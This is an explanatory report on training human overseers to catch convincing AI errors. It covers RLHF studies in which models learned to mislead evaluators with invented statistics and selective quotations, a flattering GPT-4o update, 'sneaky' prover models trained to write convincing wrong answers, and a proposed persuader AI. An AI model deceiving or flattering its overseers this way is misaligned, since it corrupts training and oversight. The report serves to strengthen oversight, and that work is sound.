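# Training Human Overseers to Catch Errors with AI-Generated Plausible Falsehoods

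## What the training consists of and how its effect is measured

Overseer training is practice in telling correct AI outputs from wrong ones that look correct. An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is right, so that a developer can train the system on the verdict or somebody can review or approve the work. In training, the overseer judges a mix of true statements that somebody has checked and false statements that look right but contain a known error, usually one that a language model wrote on request. After each judgment, the overseer learns whether it was right and, if possible, why.

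As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled trial of this whole procedure on AI overseers. Researchers have tested parts of it on other groups, including newspaper readers, doctors and airport screeners, whose tasks resemble AI oversight to varying degrees.

### Who the overseers are and what their errors do

Many overseers work for companies that sell training data to AI developers. Mercor, one such company, says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One worker in the report, under the pseudonym Katya, first wrote model answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer, and later graded conversations between a chatbot and its users. The introductory video call for the grading job began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after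 the contract, and Katya worked into the night.

Other overseers review an AI system's outputs before a decision is made. The EU's AI Act regulates this role for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. For some systems that identify people, two people with the necessary competence and training must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that, under the same article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs too much.

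An approver who misses an error lets one bad output through, while a rater who misses one also shapes the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters approve wrong answers that sound good, the training rewards the model for sounding good even when it is wrong.

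In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this with human evaluators. They used RLHF to train one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the story. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved far more of the wrong outputs afterwards.

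| Task and reward model | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on both versions of the story model and wrote slightly more tests for the programs produced after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort. The errors had become more convincing. Before RLHF, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, but it supported them with invented statistics or selectively chosen quotations. The programs produced after RLHF were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs passed them. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the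 benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the pre-RLHF version.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the experiment had a serious fault. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all, and a model in that position can only learn to sound right. When they fixed this for the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model that could fit the whole story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. The software had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task. Wen and colleagues answered that cut texts and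 limited information are part of realistic human evaluation, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper never mentions them.

The critics reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how well people would have judged the repaired model's outputs. They do not dispute the general risk, and they note that training on user reactions has already produced misleading models in practice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering. The mechanism is therefore credible, even though the size of the effect in the table is not. The criticism weakens the rise more than it weakens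 the left-hand column, which shows that people with relevant experience already approved between 30 and 47% of the wrong outputs before any RLHF.

### One training trial

In a short trial, the screen might show this sentence from a biology lesson: "In meiosis, the cell copies its DNA during prophase I, and the matching chromosomes then pair up." The overseer judges whether the sentence is true or false, answers "true", and then states a confidence, say 80%. The overseer learns only afterward that the sentence is false, and is told why. The cell copies its DNA before meiosis begins, in the S phase of interphase. The sentence is plausible because matching chromosomes do pair up during prophase I.

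The error is real and comes from the narration of a teaching video described in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). An AI system caught it, but all 12 experts who had watched the video without the AI's help had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Overseers have to give their judgment and confidence before they see the answer, since otherwise the record would not show what they would have done alone. True items have to be mixed in with the false ones, because training on errors alone would never reveal when an overseer rejects a true statement. For example, an overseer who has just learned to distrust sentences about prophase I may call the next one false even if it is the correct statement "Matching chromosomes exchange segments during prophase I".

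The instructions must also say whether the overseer is judging the conclusion or the reasoning. *Proposal on AI evaluation*, an undated forum post, suggests practice on false proofs because pupils see many correct proofs and hardly any wrong ones, and may come to trust whatever looks logical. Its example is a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, which relies on a lemma that any two natural numbers are equal. The proof establishes the lemma by subtracting one from both numbers and appealing to the smaller case. This step fails when either number is 1, because subtracting one gives 0, which the lemma doesn't cover. An overseer who answers "true" is therefore right about the conclusion but wrong about the reasoning.

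### Where the idea comes from

Much of the plan is already in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), a draft dated 7 October 2022. The Alignment Forum's *AI Persuasion* page, on a discussion site for AI alignment research, lists the post under the name of Tom Davidson. Davidson's worry was that AI systems might manipulate the people who supervise them, and the remedy was to provoke the manipulation first under controlled conditions. The steps are these:

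1. Developers train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements, some true and some false, whose truth is already known. It may use any trick that works, and it runs in a secure environment.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the exchanges and describes, in terms that people can understand, the techniques that misled them.
3. Developers train narrow "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. The detectors help people judge what other AI systems tell them, and help developers train those systems to avoid the techniques.

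Little of Davidson's draft covers training human overseers, and most of it concerns detectors. Davidson suggests teaching overseers about the biggest threats, designing training programmes, and testing whether they make people less vulnerable to particular techniques. The training of people mainly uses the draft's material, which consists of persuasive cases on both sides, with the truth known in advance. The persuader has to argue for truths as well because some techniques persuade people of truths and falsehoods almost equally, so spotting such a technique is only weak evidence that the claim is false.

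The draft distinguishes an easy version from a harder and more useful one. In the easy version, online crowd workers judge statements from science or history. In the harder one, the real overseers judge statements that resemble what AI systems do in actual use, such as explaining why a piece of code looks the way it does. They do this during their normal work, ideally unaware that deception is more likely than usual. Davidson's reasons for doubt are that some techniques may be beyond human understanding, that others may work only in a setting nobody tested, and that people who want to use the techniques could get them through a leak. The draft proposes experiments but does not report any.

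Feedback to the human judge plays a larger part in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about debates between AI systems. Two debaters argue for the two possible answers to a question, and a person who could not answer it alone decides between them. The judge states a confidence level, which determines the debaters' reward. It should stay at 50% unless one side has given fully satisfactory evidence. Over many questions, the judge also finds out which decisions were right. Bowman says this in effect trains the judge, as far as anyone can train a person for such a task.

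The first full test used people in every role, with members of New York University's debating team as debaters. The questions were about long stories that the judges had not read, from the same collection that Wen and colleagues later used. After several months of work, the judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points better than when they heard only one debater. In 6 or 7% of cases, they still confidently chose the wrong answer. The test does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the judges also gained practice and received advice, and the debates improved. The task was also easier than most oversight in one respect, because one of the two answers was always right. An overseer usually sees a single output and has to decide whether it is right.

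Bowman left open two questions that bear on any such training. The first is whether the training transfers to topics, error types or AI systems that it did not include. Judges would train on answers that people can check before working on ones they can't, and nobody had shown that the skill carries over. The second is whether human judgment has blind spots that correction cannot remove. Bowman thought the evidence on this was poor, partly because the question falls between established scientific fields.

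### How experts do without training

In the study behind the meiosis example, Dong and colleagues measured how often experts catch an AI system's errors without being trained to. They built a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on their own. The participants then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

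Some of the AI scores were planted items, or deliberate, unmarked errors. The researchers raised or lowered each of these scores by at least two points and kept 26 that a viewer could show to be wrong from the video. The experts had read the instruction "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but they did not know that any scores had been altered.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for errors of two points, 41% for three points and 55% for four. They also caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They seldom acted on what they noticed, revising their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI was right.

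This resembles real AI oversight more closely than most of the evidence on training does, because people were checking a working AI system's output and did not know where the errors were. However, a wrong score for pacing differs from a false statement of fact, and the experts' blind scores agreed only moderately with one another. A single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided the correct scores, although the result hardly changed when the team used the experts' consensus instead. People received no feedback or training, so the 44% is only a baseline.

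### Telling skill from suspicion

The two percentages in that result are the hit rate, which is the share of false items that an overseer calls false, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true items that the overseer wrongly calls false. Terminology varies between fields, so papers are easy to misread. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a person approved, which is a miss in the terms used here. Their false-positive rate of 41.0% is therefore equivalent to a hit rate of 59.0%.

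Neither rate means much alone. Someone who calls everything false has a hit rate of 100% and would get full marks on a test made up only of false items. The standard way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains with examples from memory research. Applied to oversight, the theory is that each item gives the overseer a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. False items give a stronger impression on average, but some true items seem more suspect than some false ones. The overseer calls an item false whenever the impression passes a threshold.

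Two separate things then determine the results. Discrimination is the ability to tell true from false, and corresponds to the distance between the two averages. Response bias is the overall readiness to say "false" (or "true"), and corresponds to the place of the threshold. The usual measure of discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An overseer who cannot tell true from false has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which gives a d′ of 0. A common measure of bias is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the averages, positive when the overseer is reluctant to say "false" and negative when the overseer is inclined to say it.

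For example, an overseer who calls 60% of the false items and 20% of the true ones false before training has a d′ of about 1.1, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. If the overseer calls 75% of the false items false after training, whether the training worked depends on the percentage of true items they now call false.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct overall, if half the items are false |
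|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Result A | 75% | 34% | 1.1 | −0.13 | 70.5% |
| Result B | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 77.5% |

In Result A, the overseer has become more suspicious of all outputs, and so catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. An instruction to be stricter could have had the same effect without any training. Only Result B is a gain in skill. How much the extra false alarms in Result A matter in practice depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are false in a given setting.

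Overall accuracy can mislead, although it happens to support the right conclusion in this table. The encyclopedia compares two people in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both, so they differ only in how readily they say yes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a pattern much like Result A in AI systems that check the work of other AI systems. When the checkers received more detailed records of how the work had been done, they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, while d′ stayed essentially the same. Some models showed no such shift. The checkers were already catching nearly all the planted errors, so the hit rate had little room to rise, and it is uncertain whether people would respond as language models do.

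For the teaching-video study, the formula gives a d′ of about 1.1, the same as for the imagined overseer before training, and a c of about 0.7. The experts could tell good scores from bad ones moderately well but were very reluctant to object. If the theory fits them, moving the threshold to the midpoint would have raised their catch rate from 44% to about 71% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to about 29%, without any gain in skill. If such a change followed a training course, it could easily be mistaken for an improvement in skill.

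In Wen and colleagues' study, people misjudged 58.5% of the story answers after RLHF with the task-specific reward model, up from 42.9%. About half of the answers were right, so a change of bias alone could not have pushed the error rate above the 50% expected from guessing. The evaluators' discrimination must have dropped, regardless of how the model came to be so misleading.

Measuring one overseer's improvement takes many items. With 50 false and 50 true items before training and the same number after, the improvement in Result B, about 0.4 in d′, is barely larger than its standard error. One overseer would need to judge roughly 170 items of each kind both before and after for the improvement to reach twice its standard error. It is usually better to pool the results of many overseers and compare them with a group that judged the same items without feedback, because practice alone may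 help. Short tests are also more likely to produce rates of 0% or 100%, which make z infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances) before calculating the rates.

None of these measures uses the confidence that the overseer stated in each trial. Stated confidence is needed to measure calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches the share of judgments that prove right. If an overseer is well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments made at 80% confidence should be correct. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, is one common way to score stated confidence. An overseer can improve in d′ and remain badly calibrated. In the story task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF than before. However, the pay scheme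 discouraged evaluators from answering 50%, so their stated confidence levels are not true probabilities.

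## Writing false items that are plausible and certainly false

A false item should be hard to spot but indisputably false. Overseers learn nothing from an error that everyone catches, and they may learn the wrong thing from one that experts dispute, because the label used for feedback could be wrong. Most experience with such items comes from researchers who built them to train or test AI models. Nobody seems to have compared different kinds of false item as training material for human overseers, so the evidence covers the quality of the items but not how much people learn from them.

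### The procedure

1. Choose a true text that an expert has checked, on a subject with settled answers. Contested questions, including most of philosophy, are unsuitable because nobody can be sure of the label.
2. Ask a language model to change one thing so that the text becomes false. With a single change, the feedback can point to a single place.
3. Keep the length, tone and layout the same. The model should also reword the true texts without changing their meaning, so that both kinds of item have passed through the same model.
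4. Have an expert confirm that the change is an error, mark where it is and explain it in a sentence or two, which later serves as the feedback. A second expert should judge the item without knowing the label.
5. Try the item on untrained people who resemble the future overseers.
6. Discard items that nearly everyone catches and items whose label an expert disputes.

The trial in step 5 can be small. If 20 people judge an item and half call it false, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to find the obvious items but not to rank the rest by difficulty. The people in the trial should have the same reference works and tools as the overseers, since an error they can't spot from memory may take ten seconds to look up. Each person should see only one version of a passage, because anyone who sees both can find the error by comparing them.

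The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which measures how well people tell real news headlines from false ones, was developed in a similar order. According to the University of Cambridge, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote thousands of false headlines, and an international committee of misinformation experts then narrowed them down.

Most first drafts of false items may be too easy to catch. In *FLAWS* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inserted errors into scientific papers to invalidate their claims. An automatic validity check removed only about 1% of the errors, but two filters for errors that were too easy to find removed many more. After filtering, 74% of one model's errors and 15% of the other's remained. At the lower rate, a team that needs 100 false items has to start with almost 700.

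### Which errors to include

The set should cover at least six kinds of error, and each gives the expert something different to establish.

| Kind of error | What changes | What the expert has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | A number, date or unit | The right value, and that no common rounding or definition gives the false one |
| Invented source | The text cites a study, court case or document that does not exist | That nobody can find it under a slightly different name |
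| Reversed cause | Cause and effect swap places | That the influence does not run both ways |
| Overstated scope | "Some" becomes "all", or a result for one group becomes a result for everyone | At least one clear exception |
| Invalid reasoning step | A conclusion no longer follows from what comes before it | That the step fails as written, even if the conclusion happens to be true |
| Omission | A necessary condition or exception drops out | That a reader would draw a false conclusion without it |

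Omissions are the hardest to label, since every text leaves something out. Writers can attach a question to the item, such as whether a patient could safely follow the advice as it stands, so that the missing condition makes the answer wrong and not just incomplete.

This short passage about the calendar is true:

> The Julian calendar had a leap year every four years. This made its average year about 11 minutes too long, so the spring equinox fell earlier and earlier in the calendar. Pope Gregory XIII's reform of 1582 removed three leap years in every 400 years, and several Catholic countries adopted it that year.

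Each of the following versions changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Kind of error | Changed text | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | "removed one leap year in every 400 years" | The reform removed three. Eleven minutes a year add up to about three days in 400 years, so removing one would not be enough. |
| Reversed cause | "The spring equinox fell earlier and earlier in the calendar, and this made its average year about 11 minutes too long." | The leap-year rule alone determines the average length of the year. The drift of the equinox is a result of it. |
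| Overstated scope | "and all the countries of Europe adopted it that year" | Britain, for example, kept the Julian calendar until 1752. |

An overseer can find the wrong figure by arithmetic from the passage, but needs outside knowledge to catch the overstated scope. Items that can be checked from the passage seem more likely to build a habit of checking that is useful on other subjects. Items that need outside knowledge may teach little more than a fact about Britain, unless the overseer can look things up.

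If a training set has too few kinds of error, overseers may learn to miss the others. This happened to an AI system at OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in computer code, mostly using bugs that people had inserted on purpose. The model learned not to point out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. People may not pick up the same habit, but the possibility is a good reason to match the mix of errors in the set to those that overseers meet in their own work.

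### Where false items can come from

The easiest method is to ask a model to insert the errors. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, fully automated this in live conversations. Their 115 participants, aged 8 to 18, built and tested 119 chatbots in workshops. For each request to a chatbot, a separate model graded the student's saved instructions on clarity, coherence and how specific the constraints were. If any of the three grades was low, the system generated a new reply that was fluent and in the chatbot's style but materially wrong. Otherwise the student saw the normal reply. Students could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was active.

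The researchers tested the pipeline during development to make sure the errors were plausible and preserved the style. This check suits a workshop in which students need some errors to notice, but it is too loose for training overseers. No expert can confirm a reply in the moment before a student reads it, so some of the "false" replies may have been true. The errors also depended on the quality of the instructions, so a student could learn to expect errors from a vaguely specified chatbot without getting better at finding them in the text. The middle and high school students reported greater awareness of chatbot errors after the workshops, but that was a self-assessment after a whole course, not a count of the errors they caught.

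People can insert the errors instead. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code, which is the kind of explanation that feedback should include. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

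The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than bugs that raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT output. The setup was close to real oversight because the reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. But the bugs were used to train an AI critic rather than the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) proposed having models insert the bugs as the next step.

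Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write both correct and convincingly wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. In its helpful role, the model earned reward for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, scored as convincing. In its sneaky role, it earned reward for solutions that scored well but ended in a wrong answer. Before each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds, so errors that had worked before became less likely to work again.

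Wrong solutions from the early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with one flaw. One late solution divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon and gets 3.25 gallons of paint instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons instead of three. People given a minute per problem judged fewer of the wrong solutions correctly as the rounds went on. However, this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

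An advantage of this method for overseer training is that the same model also supplies true items when it plays the helpful role. A program can label the items automatically by comparing each final answer with the known one. This limits the method to subjects where the answers are already known, and the label does not show where the error is, so an expert still has to find and mark it.

*SPC* (2025) used an automatic check on single steps. One model turns a step of a correct solution into a wrong one, and another model then tries several times to finish the solution from each version. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. This is good evidence that the altered step causes the failures, but a true but unhelpful step could also cause them, so an expert should confirm these items too.

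Finally, a team can collect errors that models make in ordinary use. Overseers will face these errors in their work, but the known ones are a biased sample because somebody has already caught them. McAleese and colleagues avoided this bias in programming, where tests can determine whether a program is right. They generated very many solutions to competition problems and obtained pairs of passing and failing programs that contractors struggled to tell apart in 20 minutes without running the code. This took a lot of computation, and few subjects have such tests. Some natural errors belong in every set, even if experts have to label them by hand, because it is uncertain how closely artificial errors resemble them.

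### How FindTheFlaws was built

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among existing collections to what overseers need for training. It consists of long answers to difficult questions, some correct and some flawed. For most of the flawed answers, experts recorded what the error is or where it occurs. Its five datasets include CELS, which covers three subjects.

| Dataset | Where the material comes from | Items | Marked reliable |
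|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | A model's own mistakes on exam questions selected to expose them | 319 | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (advanced science) | Flawed solutions written by experts | 396 | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | Correct and flawed solutions written by a model | 190 | 190 |
| Python650 (programming) | Model-written arguments for and against a program's correctness | 1,296 | 1,266 |
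| CELS Law | Model-written answers that experts judged sentence by sentence | 40 | 40 |
| CELS Surgery | The same | 220 | 212 |
| CELS Lojban (a constructed language) | The same | 192 | 120 |

When models inserted flaws on request, people reviewed the results, and experts improved or rewrote some of them. An item counted as reliable if expert annotators found the question and answer choices unambiguous and ready to use, and 2,432 of the 2,653 items passed. Failure rates varied widely by subject, from 2% of the programming items to 30% of the medical items and 38% of the Lojban items. A team planning its own set should expect similar variation.

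Recchia and colleagues also measured how often someone else named the same error as the annotators. On the medical items, a single clinician named it in 34% of the flawed answers, and the best AI model did in 80%. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the recorded flaw in 26% of these, and the best model did in 40%.

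For science and mathematics, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the recorded error in 79% of the science items and 91% of the mathematics items. Another model decided what counted as a match, so the figures depend partly on its judgment. Still, they suggest that the location of an error is often debatable even when the correct solution is available, and that having one expert mark it is not enough.

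The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A current model is therefore a useful extra check on new items, but an expert should settle any disagreement.

### When the style gives the answer away

If false items differ from true ones in wording or length, overseers can score well by learning to spot that difference. That skill will be useless on outputs from other sources. Several datasets for testing automatic error detectors have this fault.

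In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six such collections with a crude baseline that compares the wording of false answers with that of reference answers and uses no knowledge of the subject. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a set of general questions with answers written by ChatGPT. It scored 0.89 on a legal set, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. On two sets of answers that models had generated freely, it did no better than guessing.

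These figures probably overstate what overseers could pick up from wording, because overseers have no reference answer to compare with. But anyone can see how long an answer is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers tended to be longer than true ones and to vary more in length, and that simple length statistics often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. The pattern appeared both in HaluEval and in answers a model had produced on its own, so length may be a real warning sign for some models. Training items should still be equal in length, because an overseer who relies on length can judge answers without reading them and will miss a short false one.

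A simple text classifier can show whether surface features give away the false items before any overseer sees them. The team trains it on most of the items, using only features such as length, punctuation and word counts, and then tests it on the rest. The true and false versions of a passage must stay on the same side of the split, since near-identical texts on both sides would distort the result. With 100 true and 100 false items in the test, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.04 if the classifier does no better than chance. An AUC above roughly 0.58 therefore suggests that surface features are giving the false items away. The classifier must be too simple to use the meaning of the text, because otherwise it could score well by detecting the errors themselves.

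McAleese and colleagues ran this kind of check with language models of different sizes. Small models struggled to tell code with inserted bugs from other code, which suggests the inserted bugs had no trivial giveaway. Performance improved smoothly with model size.

In an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a very small classifier could tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones almost perfectly by the end of the first round, with an AUC close to 1. In the last round the AUC stayed near 0.5, which is chance level. With a different reward rule, the two roles remained easy to separate throughout. The researchers suspected that a verifier trained on easily separated solutions learns to recognise the two styles instead of judging correctness, and a human overseer could do the same. If a classifier detects a giveaway, the remedy is to have one model reword all the items, true and false, and repeat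 the test.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose 8 of 100 "false" items are true. An overseer with perfect judgment calls those eight true and, for each one, receives a wrong correction explaining an error that does not exist. This overseer has a recorded hit rate of 92%, while someone who calls every item false gets 100%, so the feedback rewards suspicion more than accurate judgment.

Wrong labels also hide progress most among the best overseers. If overseers call the eight mislabelled items false as rarely as they do other true items, the measured d′ of an overseer with a real hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20% drops from 1.1 to 1.0. With rates of 95% and 5%, it drops from 3.3 to 2.8.

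True items can also have wrong labels, especially if only one person has approved them. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate comparison, second raters working without CriticGPT gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it is not an overall error rate. Still, the results show that a second human rater can miss much of what a critic model finds, so a team should run a strong model over its true items before using them.

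Even computer-checked material can contain errors of this sort. In Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, a program verifies every step but cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 findings from an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems. The researchers could certify 398 of them mechanically, including statements with counterexamples and theorems that were only vacuously true.

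Overseers' answers can help identify wrong labels. Overseers who do well on other items should also outperform the rest on a correctly labeled item. If they do worse, the label is probably wrong and an expert should review the item again. Overseers also need an easy way to contest a correction. When an objection turns out to be right, the team should tell everyone who received the wrong feedback, since they may have already learned the error.

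### Whether the items could help deceivers

Research into what deceives people is also useful to those who want to deceive. Critics of Davidson's proposal to train AI persuaders compared it with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. They feared that effective techniques would reach criminals, autocrats and other AI systems. Training people to resist these techniques might also come too late, because untrained people would stay vulnerable and resisting a technique may be harder than using it.

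Defenders of such research reply that mass deception is profitable enough that others will develop the techniques anyway, so it is better to know them. This argument is persuasive only for techniques that others would have found. One supporter of the proposal agreed, and wanted researchers to check beforehand whether their work would create techniques that would not otherwise exist.

A simpler reply is that most false items contain no deceptive technique. A deceiver could ask an ordinary language model for a passage about the calendar with a wrong number in it. The objection is much stronger against a model that has been rewarded for convincing people of falsehoods, because anyone who obtains the model can use it. It also applies to detailed records of which errors fooled which people, but a team can keep those records private and still explain every error to its own overseers.

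McAleese and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a model that finds bugs for reviewers can also find them for attackers. They judged that CriticGPT was not good enough to make a difference to computer security, but they were assessing a 2024 model, so their conclusion can't be extended to current ones. The risk of misuse is a reason to begin overseer training with ordinary inserted errors, and to train a convincingly wrong model only if those errors have become too easy for overseers and the team can keep the model secure.

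## Practice on labelled items with feedback

Overseers who practise on labelled items learn a category from examples instead of from a rule, which psychologists call inductive learning. People have learned to tell apart bird species, painters' styles and X-ray findings this way. Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, suggested using hard cases with known answers to train or screen people who check AI systems' claims, but did not test the idea. The closest tests so far used news headlines.

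### A trial that found no benefit

In *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) divided 282 US adults from an online platform for paid research participants into four groups. One group classified 42 headlines, half of them true, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Another did the same with game features such as a progress bar and badges. A third played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread misinformation to learn its techniques, and the fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines, half of them true, on a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

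The researchers measured discrimination by the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.79 without training, 0.79 after plain practice, 0.81 after practice with game features and 0.79 after *Bad News*. The Bayes factor was 0.026, which means the data fit "no difference between the groups" about 38 times better than a real difference.

This result is weaker evidence against practice than it seems. The Bayes factor covers all four groups at once, and its default settings mainly compare "no difference" with moderate differences. If practice had the small effect that later experiments found, a comparison of 70 trained and 72 untrained people would have detected it only about 30% of the time. Ratings of individual headlines also suggest a small effect. Each practice group rated only 3 of the 18 false headlines as more reliable than untrained people did.

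### Three experiments with longer training

Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, redesigned the training. It now used 64 headlines, each with a picture, and took about 15 minutes:

1. Participants read 32 headlines that already carried the label "true" or "false", in runs of eight of the same kind.
2. They wrote down what the true headlines had in common, and then did the same for the false ones.
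3. They classified 32 more headlines, with true and false ones mixed, and learned after each answer whether it was right.
4. They described any differences they had noticed between true and false headlines.

After every eight headlines, they also predicted how well they would recognise true and false headlines later. Nobody gave them any rules or told them why a headline was false.

The researchers published their plans in advance for all three experiments, which had 1,135 participants in total. In the table, d (which is different from d′) is the gap between the trained and untrained groups' average AUC, measured in standard deviations.

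| | 2023 study | 2026, experiment 1 | 2026, experiment 2 | 2026, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 282 | 214 | 483 | 438 |
| Training headlines | 42 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Order during classification | Random within three fixed blocks | Easy to hard | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
| What the untrained group did | Nothing | Nothing | Played *Pac-Man* for 15 minutes | Nothing |
| New headlines in the test | 36 | 30 | 34 | 30 each, from a pool of 57 |
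| AUC, untrained | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| AUC, trained | 0.79 (0.81 with game features) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| d | Not reported | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Bayes factor | 0.026 (all four groups) | 1.22 | 0.38 | 12.92 |

Only experiment 3 gives strong evidence of a benefit. Its rise in AUC corresponds to an increase in d′ from roughly 0.9 to 1.1. The pooled effect across the three experiments was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.35), so the average trained participant did better than about 59% of the untrained ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 with a test as short as this one, an organisation would need about 270 trained and 270 untrained overseers.

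There are two reasons for caution about even this small effect. The result was weakest in experiment 2, the only one in which the untrained group spent as long on the study as the trained group. In experiment 1, the researchers recruited the two groups a day apart instead of assigning people at random.

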